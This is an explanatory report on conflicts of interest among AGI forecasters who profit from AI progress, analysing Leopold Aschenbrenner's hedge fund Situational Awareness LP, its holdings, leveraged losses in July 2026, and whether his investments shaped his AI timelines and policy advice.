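# AGI forecasters who run investment funds or hold equity in AI automation

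## How a forecaster can profit from faster AI progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers have tried for decades to estimate when it will arrive, and people in the field call such an estimate a timeline. Some of the best-known forecasters, and some of the people best known for warning about the dangers of AI, also stand to profit if the technology advances quickly, because they run investment funds, have founded AI companies or own shares in the laboratories that build the most capable systems. They have a conflict of interest because their private interest could influence judgements that others rely on, whether or not it does.

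### Who makes the forecasts and who uses them

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods. Academics survey AI researchers. The website Metaculus pools its users' estimates. Modellers project when computers will match some estimate of the brain's processing power. The research institutes Epoch AI and METR measure trends, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and extend them into the future. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues used language models to draft most of the review, and directed and checked the work.

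AGI forecasts differ widely, partly because they answer different questions. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. The Metaculus median, which uses a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than many others, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

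Governments, donors and companies act on forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and investors use them to decide which companies to own. When RAND ran policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how soon they expected it. Ajeya Cotra built one of the most influential timeline models for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving; her 2020 version put the median arrival around 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists, proven forecasters and the public every month. Its paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites policymakers' routine consultation of experts as one reason for the survey.

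### The ways to profit

Anyone with a brokerage account can buy publicly traded shares in companies that make chips, run data centres or supply data centres with power. This is a long position, which gains when the share price rises. An investor who expects AI to replace a company's product can take a short position, which gains when that company's share price falls.

A private stake is a share in a company that isn't listed on a stock exchange. Its value changes mainly when the company raises money and new investors agree on a price, and the owner often cannot sell between funding rounds. Founders hold the largest private stakes relative to what they paid, since they usually put in years of work and little cash. Employees of AI companies receive part of their pay as shares or options that vest over several years, which means they gradually earn the right to keep them. An engineer who joined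 a successful laboratory early may have most of her wealth in its equity.

Fund managers profit from their clients' money as well as their own by charging a performance fee, which is a share of the fund's profits. Suppose a manager runs a $100 million fund, of which she owns $5 million and her clients own $95 million, and she receives 20% of the clients' profits. If the fund doubles, she earns $19 million from the clients' $95 million profit and $5 million from her own stake, for a total of $24 million. Investing alone, she would have made $5 million from the same forecast. Many funds also charge a yearly fee on the assets they manage, whatever the result, so a forecast can earn its author money just by attracting clients.

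These forecasters can profit before AGI arrives. A share price reflects what investors expect, so a shareholder gains when other investors become more optimistic, but gains nothing from a correct forecast that everyone already shared when she bought. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay on AGI in June 2024 and launched a hedge fund at the same time. He told a podcast that if investors priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x" (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*).

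A forecaster can therefore profit by persuading others. Traders call it "talking one's book" when someone publicly makes claims that would raise the value of what he already owns. A well-known forecaster may do this without intending to. In November 2026 Aschenbrenner's letter to his investors circulated widely, and shares in a little-known computing provider that he favoured rose by more than 50% within days, according to the Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important*. The timing suggests that the letter raised the price, but there may have been other causes.

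### Distorted belief, distorted speech and acceleration

Critics of these arrangements tend to run together three worries that need different evidence.

One concern is that a financial stake distorts what the forecaster believes, even if the forecaster is honest. A person with a large position may, without noticing, look harder for flaws in bad news than in good news, or spend more time with people who share the bet. Participants in a thread that Chris Leong opened on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that includes many AI-risk researchers, argued about Mechanize, a startup that three people from Epoch AI founded to help AI replace human workers. One wrote that money can cause a decision while the person sincerely feels that other reasons did, but added that he had no way of knowing whether this had happened at Mechanize. Another worried about incentives across the whole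 field, writing that "the disparity in returns to optimism is epistemically toxic," because optimists about AI easily find ventures that pay them for as long as they do not change their minds, while pessimists mostly do not find such ventures.

A forecaster might also publicly predict AGI in 2030 while expecting it in 2040, but subtler forms of deception are more likely, such as leaving out doubts or publishing good news promptly and bad news late. Sarma and colleagues point out a similar problem in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the odds serve as a public forecast. Someone with a stake in AI companies may have reason to push the odds towards early AGI to influence what others believe. Few people trade on questions that will take decades to settle, so a rich participant could move the odds cheaply and might lose much less on the bet than he gains on his shares.

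Even an accurate and candid forecaster could, by investing, speed up the arrival of a technology that he considers dangerous. The effect depends on how much he invests and where the money goes. Buying a listed share from another investor gives the company no cash, although strong demand raises the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later. Buying new shares from a startup pays for its staff and computers directly. A participant in the forum discussion *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who advises against investing in companies that could plausibly be short of funds. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Goldman that a fund as large as Aschenbrenner's is "meaningfully providing capital".

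Forecasters can speed up AI even when they have no financial stake in it. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic timelines attract money and talent, which may make the optimistic outcome more likely. They cite the precedent of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasters who sold their shares would stop contributing to faster progress through investment, but their forecasts could still contribute to it.

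### Telling selection from influence

Finding that people who own AI shares forecast earlier AGI than people who do not would show very little about whether ownership influences forecasts. Someone who expects fast progress has a good reason to buy AI shares, so the forecast may have led to the purchase.

Forecasters who own AI shares can have much shorter timelines than those who don't, even if owning the shares changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 50 of 100 forecasters expect AGI within ten years and 50 expect it later, and that 30 of the first group and 5 of the second buy AI shares. If nobody changes their forecast, 30 of the 35 owners (86%) expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20 of the 65 non-owners (31%).

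Selection of this kind surely happens. The question that opened the forum discussion about stocks mentioned "a lot of interest" among effective altruists in securities that would gain from AGI. In this case, people believed in AGI before they looked for investments. The belief and the investment may also have a common source. A job at an AI laboratory brings inside knowledge, optimistic colleagues and equity, any of which could be associated with a short timeline.

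Not everyone with a financial stake in AI has short timelines. According to a commenter in Leong's thread, one of Mechanize's founders has said that AGI is 30 to 40 years away. This is weaker evidence against financial influence on forecasts than it looks, because a company that sells training data to AI laboratories can prosper for decades before AGI arrives. The relevant forecast is the one that a holding's value depends on, which for many AI businesses is a forecast of next year's spending.

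It would help more to know whether a forecaster published her timeline before she invested. If she did, the investment cannot have produced the timeline, unless she was already planning to buy. Aschenbrenner's essay and fund appeared together, so one has to look at his earlier writing to see whether his timeline came before the fund.

Changes to a forecast after the purchase are even more informative, especially when the news is bad for the investment. Several forecasters lengthened their timelines in late 2025. Sarma and colleagues record that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. If owners of AI shares shortened their timelines on good news as readily as everyone else but consistently failed to lengthen them on bad news, that would suggest their investments were influencing their forecasts. A single forecaster who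 doesn't lengthen their timeline could be stubborn or have read the evidence differently.

Comparing these forecasters with others who own no AI shares would show how people without such holdings respond to the same evidence, provided both groups forecast the same thing. The two survey medians, 2047 and 2116, are 69 years apart because the questions differed, and a difference in definitions between owners and non-owners could likewise be mistaken for bias. Forecasters who own no shares can still have an interest in the answer. A researcher whose grants depend on donors believing that AGI is near has a financial reason to find that plausible, and a professor known for scepticism has something to lose from changing his mind.

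Scored predictions would be stronger evidence than any of this, but none exist for AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past timeline predictions, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Observers can score shorter-term predictions about test results, company revenue or spending on data centres. The scores show whether a forecaster regularly errs in the direction that benefits his portfolio, although skill at short-term questions may not carry over to AGI.

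### Whether a stake makes a forecaster more credible

Many people would see a forecaster's decision to put her savings behind a prediction as evidence that she means it, rather than as a cause for concern. Tabarrok (2012) argues in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* that willingness to bet signals honest belief, because a bet costs more to someone who is bluffing. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and a friend of Aschenbrenner, similarly defended the hedge fund to Goldman as Aschenbrenner "literally putting my money where my mouth is". A spokesperson for the fund said that almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in it.

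Investing in line with a forecast is good evidence that the forecaster believes it. It is much weaker evidence that money hasn't shaped the belief, since people can sincerely believe something false and lose money on it. It has no bearing on AI acceleration.

A portfolio is also an imprecise guide to its owner's beliefs. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether commentators should have to reveal their investments, which he called their "real bets", Caplan (2009) replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that a portfolio is a bet on a narrow range of questions bundled tightly together. The owner of an index fund is betting simultaneously on economic policy, the economy's resilience and the reward for bearing risk, but only on how they affect share prices. Caplan did think it fair to ask about the holdings of anyone who makes claims about financial markets. *Bets do not (necessarily)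 reveal beliefs* relays the blogger Noah Smith's separate point that a bet may be a hedge. A translator who thinks AGI unlikely might buy AI shares as insurance against losing her work to it.

Tabarrok proposed a cleaner design for the election forecaster Nate Silver, then at the *New York Times*. The newspaper would bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his own model implied, pick the side at random, and tell him which side only after the election. Silver would have no financial reason to prefer either candidate, whereas an owner of AI shares has chosen her side and knows which it is. If each contract pays a fixed sum, Silver would win zero on average whatever probability he published, but his winnings would vary least when his probability was right. Someone who dislikes risk would therefore do best by being accurate.

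A financial stake encourages careful forecasting only if the forecaster loses money when the forecast is wrong, and a performance fee weakens that link. Suppose the invented $100 million fund takes a gamble with no expected profit, with one chance in three of doubling and two in three of halving. If the fund doubles, the manager gains $24 million from her fee and her own investment. If it halves, she loses $2.5 million and her clients lose $47.5 million. On average, she gains about $6.3 million and the clients lose the same amount. If the whole $100 million were hers, her expected gain would be zero. Some contracts reduce the imbalance by withholding new fees until the fund has recovered its losses, and a manager has much more to lose if nearly all her wealth is in the fund than if only 5% of it is. The risk to founders and employees falls somewhere in between. If the company fails, they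 lose the value of their shares and perhaps years of better pay elsewhere, but seldom their savings.

A forecaster's fund may lose heavily for reasons other than a wrong forecast. In July 2026, Aschenbrenner's fund fell 67% from its June high, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion*. Yet *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* account in which several of his 2024 predictions about AI, including the scale of spending on infrastructure, had by then come true or soon would. A fund can collapse because it bought the wrong chipmaker or borrowed too much, and it can also grow rich in a boom that ends without AGI. Investors are least likely to lose money on a wrong forecast when it is long-range, because they can sell before the date arrives. Someone who persuades the market in 2026 that AGI will come by 2030 can sell in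 2027, and if 2030 passes without it, the loss falls on whoever bought the shares.

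## Situational Awareness LP: what the fund owns and how it has performed

Leopold Aschenbrenner had no professional investing experience when he started Situational Awareness LP, the hedge fund he named after his June 2024 essay. The fund grew from little more than $100 million to nearly $40 billion in under two years, then lost two-thirds of its value in a month.

Much of what outsiders know about the fund comes from a 167-page letter that Aschenbrenner sent to his investors on 24 November 2026. A stock analyst later posted it online, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). 晓静 (2026) covers the letter in detail for the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. Another detailed summary, *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), is a repost of an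 article from ZeroHedge, a financial blog that had mocked the fund for months. The returns in the letter are the fund's own figures.

### From the AI-risk community to a hedge fund

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at 15, co-founded its effective altruism group and graduated at the top of his class at 19. In February 2022 he joined the FTX Future Fund, a charity founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that November, and the charity turned out to have spent money belonging to the exchange's customers. Goldman writes that there is no evidence the charity's staff knew. Aschenbrenner worked there with Avital Balwit, who is now chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Aschenbrenner and Balwit married in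 the summer of 2026.

In 2023 Aschenbrenner moved to OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 and said he had leaked internal information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers, which he called normal practice at the company. He believed OpenAI really fired him over a memo criticising its security. OpenAI denied this.

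Two months later, he published the essay and announced the fund, but the fund took longer to start. According to *situational awareness lp*, by the blogger kiankyars (2026), the fund's website dates its founding to September 2024. The investor letter dates its launch to November.

The fund's first backers were Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Patrick Collison reportedly met Aschenbrenner at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got to know him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023, before the essay made him famous. A spokesperson told Goldman that by October 2025 the fund's clients also included wealthy families, institutions and university-style endowments.

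Aschenbrenner hired Carl Shulman, a better-known forecaster, as his director of research. Shulman had long studied AI timelines and governance within the AI-risk community, and had once worked at Clarium Capital, Peter Thiel's hedge fund. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, a German investment article, calls him Aschenbrenner's partner. Partners in a fund usually share its profits, but neither account gives the size of Shulman's stake. AI shares fell sharply in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Graham Duncan, who invests in the fund and advises it, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman had already been following DeepSeek, judged that other investors were overreacting, and bought.

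Situational Awareness LP started with slightly more than $100 million according to the letter, but about $225 million according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*. The higher figure might include money that clients had promised but not yet paid in. The letter's figure is the better one to use because the letter is closer to the fund's accounts.

### What the fund bought

Aschenbrenner told one investor that AGI would affect the global economy so much that he could fully capture the gains only in the most liquid markets. He therefore set up a hedge fund instead of a venture capital fund. He planned to buy listed shares in companies that supply the AI industry and short companies in industries that might fall behind.

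Large US fund managers must list certain holdings in a 13F filing within 45 days of the end of each quarter. In the first half of 2025, Aschenbrenner's filings included the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom and the power producer Vistra. He also reported call options on about $459 million of Intel shares. Call options give their owner the right to buy shares at a set price, so they gain value when the share price rises. Intel's shares climbed that summer after the US government and Nvidia bought stakes in the company.

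By the end of 2025, the fund had shifted its emphasis towards electricity and data centres. Its largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that can power a data centre without waiting for a grid connection, according to Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*. The fund also owned shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, and in several bitcoin miners, such as Cipher Mining and IREN. Bitcoin miners already have sites with large electricity supplies and can convert these sites to run AI systems. The filing for 31 March 2026 listed additional miners, including Riot, according to *New Situational Awareness LP 13F filing* (2026), from the newsletter Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker, in which Anthropic's model Claude analysed the filing.

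Aschenbrenner's most successful listed investment was in computer memory. AI systems need a lot of memory to handle long documents or run many tasks at once. According to the letter, the fund first bought shares in SK Hynix, a South Korean memory maker, at about 180,000 won each. The price later rose roughly 16-fold, to about 2.92 million won, before falling by almost two-thirds. The fund also bought shares in two other memory makers, Kioxia and Sandisk.

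Its short positions were mainly in software and IT outsourcing companies, such as Adobe, Workday and Cognizant, because Aschenbrenner expected AI to take over their work. He also shorted Micron, an American memory maker, to protect the fund against a general fall in memory shares.

Aschenbrenner had planned to invest in listed companies, but his largest investment by late 2026 was a stake in Anthropic that he had bought privately. The fund first invested in early 2025, when investors valued the company at about $60 billion. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the offer price was 14.8 times what the fund had first paid, according to the letter. The fund also backed MatX, a startup that designs AI chips, as The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* noted.

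Aschenbrenner writes in the letter that he and his wife, who works at Anthropic, never share confidential company information. He adds that staff now need approval before trading Anthropic shares.

Stephan's *Mega-bulish für die Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), citing MarketWatch, reports that about half of the roughly $10 billion the fund still managed in November was in Anthropic. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) puts 70% of the portfolio in listed companies and 30% in private ones. The two estimates are compatible because the second counts Anthropic as listed. If both are right, about 20% of the fund was in other listed companies, and about 80% was in private stakes before Anthropic's listing.

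### Why a 13F total is not the fund's assets

The totals in Situational Awareness's 13F filings have been far above the fund's actual size in some quarters and far below it in others, though journalists often treat a 13F total as a fund's size.

Part of the problem is that managers report options at the value of the shares they cover, which is usually many times what the options cost. If a fund pays $5 million for options on $100 million of shares, the filing lists $100 million, although the fund can lose only $5 million.

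A filing's total can also combine bets that prices will rise with bets that they will fall. The total for 31 March 2026 was $13.68 billion, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), with $8.46 billion in put options on chip companies and $5.22 billion in everything else. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a set price, so it gains value when the share price falls. The same article describes Aschenbrenner as having more than doubled his portfolio in three months, but most of the increase was in bets that chip shares would fall.

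These filings omit much of the fund, including short sales, private stakes and most shares that trade only abroad, so they would not show its position in Anthropic or, probably, SK Hynix. They also leave out debt. At the end of 2025 the fund reported US holdings of about $5.5 billion, but according to the letter, its net assets (what remains after subtracting debts) were slightly more than $4 billion.

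The filing for 30 September 2026 is misleading in the other direction. Its total was only $1.58 billion, when the fund still managed around $10 billion. Business Standard lists what was in it:

| Holding at 30 September 2026 | Type | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| SharonAI (AI computing) | Shares | $440.7 million |
| CleanSpark (bitcoin mining and data centres) | Shares | $38.9 million |
| IREN (bitcoin mining and data centres) | Shares | $21.6 million |
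| Bitdeer (bitcoin mining and data centres) | Shares | $20.3 million |
| Fermi (power and data centres) | Shares | $11.3 million |
| Bloom Energy (fuel cells) | Call options | $389.2 million |
| Nebius (AI computing) | Call options | $332.6 million |
| Sandisk (memory) | Call options | $182.7 million |
| Roundhill Memory ETF (a fund of memory shares) | Call options | $140.3 million |

The call options made up about two-thirds of the total. The shares the fund owned were worth about $533 million, most of it in one small company.

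### Returns

The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, according to Goldman, and 193% over the whole year, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*. In 2026 it was up 270% by the end of May and 439% by the end of June, then lost 67% in July. A small recovery in August and September left it down 65% for the third quarter and up 88.5% for the first nine months of the year.

A gain of 88.5% is compatible with a 65% loss because the percentages apply to different amounts, as IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* shows with examples of £100 investments. An investment made at the start of 2026 would have grown to £539 by the end of June, and the 65% loss would then have cut it to about £189. An investment made at the start of 2025 would have been worth roughly £550 by September 2026, and one made at the end of June 2026 would have been worth £35.

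The fund was also much larger when it lost money than when it made most of its gains. According to the letter, its net assets rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026, to nearly $40 billion, and about 90% of the increase, or about $32 billion, was profit. July's 67% loss on nearly $40 billion is about $26 billion, roughly four-fifths of that profit. Some newspapers put the fund's peak at $45 billion, but that figure includes borrowed money, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*.

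The published returns stop at 30 September, just before AI shares fell again. In October, SharonAI lost 58%, IREN 41% and Nebius 35%. Business Standard notes that the filing cannot show whether Aschenbrenner still owned them by then. If he did, the fund's gain for the year is probably smaller than 88.5%, although it also depends on the fund's Anthropic stake, which is worth far more than these holdings combined.

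### How borrowing forced the July sale

Situational Awareness had borrowed from banks, which could make margin calls (demands for more collateral) as its investments fell in value. The fund therefore couldn't wait for prices to recover, unlike one that invests only its clients' money.

At the start of July the fund had $1.60 in long positions and $1 in short positions for every dollar of capital, according to the letter. The shorts were supposed to limit its losses if AI shares fell. But SK Hynix and Kioxia fell by 55% to 65%, while Micron, which the fund had shorted, fell by only about 30%. The software and outsourcing companies it had shorted rose by 30% to 50%, so it lost money on both its long and short positions. The put options it had bought to protect against a crash were on the shares that fell least.

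Losses of this kind raise a fund's leverage, the ratio of its positions to its capital, even if it borrows nothing more. A hypothetical fund with $100 of capital, $160 in long positions and $100 in shorts has positions worth 2.6 times its capital. If the longs fall by 30% and the shorts are unchanged overall, the fund loses $48, leaving it with $52 of capital and $212 in positions, or about 4.1 times its capital. To get back to 2.6 times, it must close about $77 of those positions, probably at bad prices.

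This may help explain why accounts of the fund's borrowing differ so much. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* describes about four dollars of shares per dollar of capital, which implies less debt. The letter's figures are for the start of July. The other accounts may describe a date after the losses had begun, and may also leave out the private stakes, which count as capital but are hard to borrow against.

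By 22 July the fund was down 31% for the month before fees. Two days later, Aschenbrenner wrote to clients about its 439% gain in the first half and invited them to add money on 1 August. He called it "a particularly good time to add funds", according to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026). Money added then would have missed the July loss.

The fund sold shares to meet its banks' demands, but the sales pushed prices down further and led to new demands. The *Journal* reported that rival traders worked out what the fund owned and shorted the same shares, expecting it would have to sell. Aschenbrenner later compared the episode to a bank run. To raise cash, he also approached two venture capital firms about selling the fund's private stakes, including $3.5 billion of Anthropic shares, but the deal fell through.

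Overnight on 29–30 July, Aschenbrenner sold a large block of listed shares and closed all the short positions. Newspapers identified the buyer as Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, which reportedly paid more than 10% below market prices. Aschenbrenner does not name the buyer in the letter. Some of the shares rose 20% or more that day, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*.

Selling everything to one buyer may have prevented a worse collapse. The finance blog Streetwise Professor compares the sale with the sale of shares held for Archegos, an investment firm that failed in 2021. Archegos's banks had agreed to sell the shares slowly, but each stood to lose less by selling before the others. Morgan Stanley sold $5 billion of shares first, and the rest rushed to follow. Once Citadel owned the whole block, it had no rival sellers of this kind.

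It is unclear how much the fund sold. According to the letter, it sold half of its listed long positions, while The Decoder reported that nearly all of the listed portfolio went to Citadel. Mint valued the block at about $16 billion. If that was half, another $16 billion would have remained, but the whole fund had only about $10 billion left, with no debt, so it presumably sold other shares around the same time. According to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, nearly all of the $10 billion was in unlisted companies such as Anthropic.

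Aschenbrenner took responsibility in the November letter and blamed the way he had built the fund. He wrote that AI shares had fallen so far that July "should have been a 50%+ drawdown" in any case. He also argued that nothing about the companies themselves had set off the crash. ZeroHedge counters that the crash was foreseeable, and points out that it had warned in mid-June about the rising cost of borrowing to buy AI shares. The two explanations are compatible, because prices can fall without bad news about AI when too many investors have borrowed to buy the same shares. A fund with large debts of its own is badly placed to survive such a fall.

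The US Securities and Exchange Commission has asked the fund questions about July, according to the letter. Aschenbrenner has stopped borrowing and shorting, is hiring a chief risk officer and is not accepting new money for now. He expects to short again eventually, and possibly to borrow less than before. Sen reports in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* that Aschenbrenner has discussed a relaunch with banks and investors. The call options in the September filing fit his decision to stop borrowing. They can quickly lose all their value, but a fund that has paid for them in full will not face a margin call if they do.

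### Whether the fund speeds AI up

Most of the fund's trading has probably done little to speed up AI, because buying listed shares and options from other investors helps a company only by raising its share price. That probably matters most for small companies that need a lot of outside finance, possibly including SharonAI, whose shares jumped after the November letter circulated. The former bitcoin miners also depend on investors' confidence. Hindustan Times describes their managers as struggling to persuade bondholders that their contracts with AI laboratories will pay off. A well-known investor's support could make it cheaper for them to build data centres, but there is no direct evidence that any of them raised money because of the fund. Trading can also push share prices down, as the forced sales in July did for the same kinds of companies. The put options in March were bets against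 chipmakers.

The private investments are more likely to have mattered, since they can pay for newly issued shares. If the fund's Anthropic stake was worth $5 billion at the offer price and the fund had bought all of it at the early 2025 valuation, it would have cost roughly $340 million. That is more than the fund's starting capital, so Aschenbrenner may have bought part of the stake later at higher prices, which would make the total cost greater. The fund may also have bought some of the shares from existing owners, in which case Anthropic received nothing for them.

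Several hundred million dollars would have been significant to Anthropic in 2025, when its revenue for the first nine months was $2.5 billion. But the investment sped up Anthropic's work only to the extent that the company would otherwise have raised less. If another investor would have bought the same shares at the same price, the fund changed who profited but not Anthropic's budget. By late 2026, the fund's money mattered much less. According to Stephan, Anthropic had by then committed to spend about $901 billion, mostly on computing power, over periods running as late as 2045. The fund's entire assets were about 1% of that.

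A young company such as MatX has fewer other sources of capital, so an early investment may determine whether it can hire engineers or make its first chips. The size of the fund's investment in MatX is not public. In 2025, the former effective altruism strategist told Goldman that the fund was a meaningful source of capital. At the time, the fund managed about $1.5 billion and mostly traded listed shares, so the remark fits its private investments better than the fund as a whole.

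The fund is also an Anthropic customer. Its 28 employees spend about $20 million a year on Claude, an unusually large amount for a firm of that size but only about 0.025% of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

Aschenbrenner claims in the letter that the fund brokered the first meeting between Anthropic and SK Hynix. Memory is one of the main constraints on AI computing, so the introduction could have helped Anthropic more than the fund's money did. In May 2026 Anthropic named SK Hynix one of its strategic partners, and by July the two had signed a supply agreement, according to Business Today's *Anthropic signs supply deal with Samsung, SK hynix*. Fortune (2026) reported that the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group said Anthropic had also asked for supplies to make its own chips.

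The claim comes from the fund, which gains from appearing well connected, and it does not establish that the meeting led to the agreement. Anthropic also signed with Samsung and named Micron as a partner, so it was seeking memory from several suppliers and would very likely have approached SK Hynix anyway. An introduction might have brought the deal forward by some months. The fund had invested in both Anthropic and SK Hynix and stood to profit from the deal through either investment.

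## Do Aschenbrenner's investments affect his forecasts and policy advice?

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, when he was still planning his fund. He sent his investors the 167-page letter in November 2026, when the fund managed about $10 billion, roughly half of it in Anthropic shares. Comparing the two documents may help show whether owning shares in AI companies has changed his forecasts or recommendations.

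### What he predicted in 2024 and in 2026

In the essay, Aschenbrenner forecast that AGI, which he defined as AI able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, would arrive by about 2027. The blog Residual Research quotes his forecast that by the end of the decade "we will have superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability. He reached these dates mainly by extending trends. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the computing power used to train the largest systems had grown roughly threefold a year for almost a decade, and that he expected this growth to continue.

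His policy advice followed from his forecast dates for AGI. According to The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI's Most Dangerous Secrets?*, he wanted to warn people that AI was the most important national-security challenge since the atomic bomb. He urged the United States to keep its lead over China, and urged AI laboratories to protect their models and research from foreign spies. He also thought the government would, and should, take charge of AGI development in a national project.

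In the letter, Aschenbrenner forecasts that Claude will automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% of it by November, according to Freedom Bunker. He expects AI researchers better than any human by the end of that year and superintelligence in 2028, "barring a regulatory ban", as Mint quotes him. He argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that 2027 will therefore bring roughly three years of progress at the old pace. Part of this forecast has little support, since he extended one curve to a level of automation that no task has yet reached, and he concedes in a note that the line is an assumption.

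Aschenbrenner's forecast dates have hardly moved in two and a half years. He still expects AI that can do an AI researcher's job in 2027, and his 2028 date is a more precise version of "by the end of the decade". In his boldest new forecast, he expects Anthropic and OpenAI together to reach more than $1 trillion in annualised revenue by the end of 2027. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Anthropic's was $81 billion in October 2026.

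He suggests two ways to reach $1 trillion in revenue. The laboratories could capture about 3% of the $30 trillion that the world pays white-collar workers, or 50,000 people could each spend $20 million a year on AI, which is what he estimates a typical Anthropic researcher uses. Freedom Bunker objects that Anthropic's own use is a cost and brings in no revenue. Few outside customers spend nearly that much. Even Aschenbrenner's fund, an unusually heavy user, spends about $700,000 a year per employee, so each of the 50,000 people would have to spend 28 times as much.

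Aschenbrenner's 2024 predictions have done fairly well so far. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates three of eight as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. These are one person's grades, and the author asked readers to check them. Aschenbrenner also predicted that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. That is too vague to score exactly, but it looks right at least for mathematics. In the letter he cites machine proofs of two Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions that each carry a $1 million reward.

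His clear failure was predicting that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade. According to the scorecard, this also weakens the essay's argument about China, because guarding the laboratories' secrets does less to preserve an American lead if open models stay close to the best ones. The same error could hurt his fund, because free alternatives limit what Anthropic can charge. Gavin Baker, of the investment firm Atreides, told readers of the 2026 letter to be cautious for a similar reason, since its investment case depends on the leading laboratories staying ahead of competitors.

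### What he disclosed, and when he formed his views

Aschenbrenner was open about the fund when he published the essay. Patel began his interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released the same day, by announcing that his guest was launching an investment firm and naming its first backers. They discussed the fund for about ten minutes near the end. The fund owned nothing yet, so Aschenbrenner had no specific holdings to disclose. In the 2026 letter, he told investors about the Anthropic stake and his wife's job at the company.

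Disclosure on the day of publication does not show whether Aschenbrenner made the forecast before he planned to profit from it. Because he launched the fund so soon after leaving OpenAI, some former colleagues speculated to Goldman that he had been preparing it while still there. Goldman reports no evidence for this beyond the timing.

There is better evidence that Aschenbrenner held some of the essay's views before he had any fund. In his disputed security memo at OpenAI, he had already called the company's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". A former colleague remembered him giving a company-wide talk that previewed themes of the essay. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken what was already accepted wisdom inside the leading laboratories and packaged it well. This makes it less likely that the fund produced his timeline, although staff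 at those laboratories usually own shares in them and so have their own financial interest.

### The argument from incentives

Soon after Aschenbrenner announced the fund, a critic in the effective altruism community argued that it would give him and his backers a financial reason to want faster progress towards AGI, even if that made AI less safe. The critic thought the backers would also push him in that direction, because investors such as Patrick Collison seemed more interested in economic and technological progress than in the risks of AI. This argument does not depend on anyone being dishonest. A fund manager who came to believe that AI should slow down would have to admit to his clients and himself that their investments should grow more slowly.

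The critic also listed ways the fund might do good. Work on AI risk depends on few donors, and Aschenbrenner could become another. Running the fund might also give him useful connections and a better understanding of the industry, which could improve his writing and important decisions about AI. He has gained the connections. No donations appear in the accounts of the November letter, and the fund's losses in July left him with less to give.

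Former OpenAI colleagues, speaking anonymously, made harsher accusations to Goldman. One said that many people agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapproved of his "raising money based off AGI hype, even if the hype is justified", and of his stoking a race with China. Another thought he either had stopped worrying about human extinction or was being disingenuous. A former governance researcher said that some people who feared extinction now disliked him because they thought he had sold out. Others in the same circles agreed with most of his predictions and were glad he had brought them to a wider public. Aschenbrenner declined to comment for the article.

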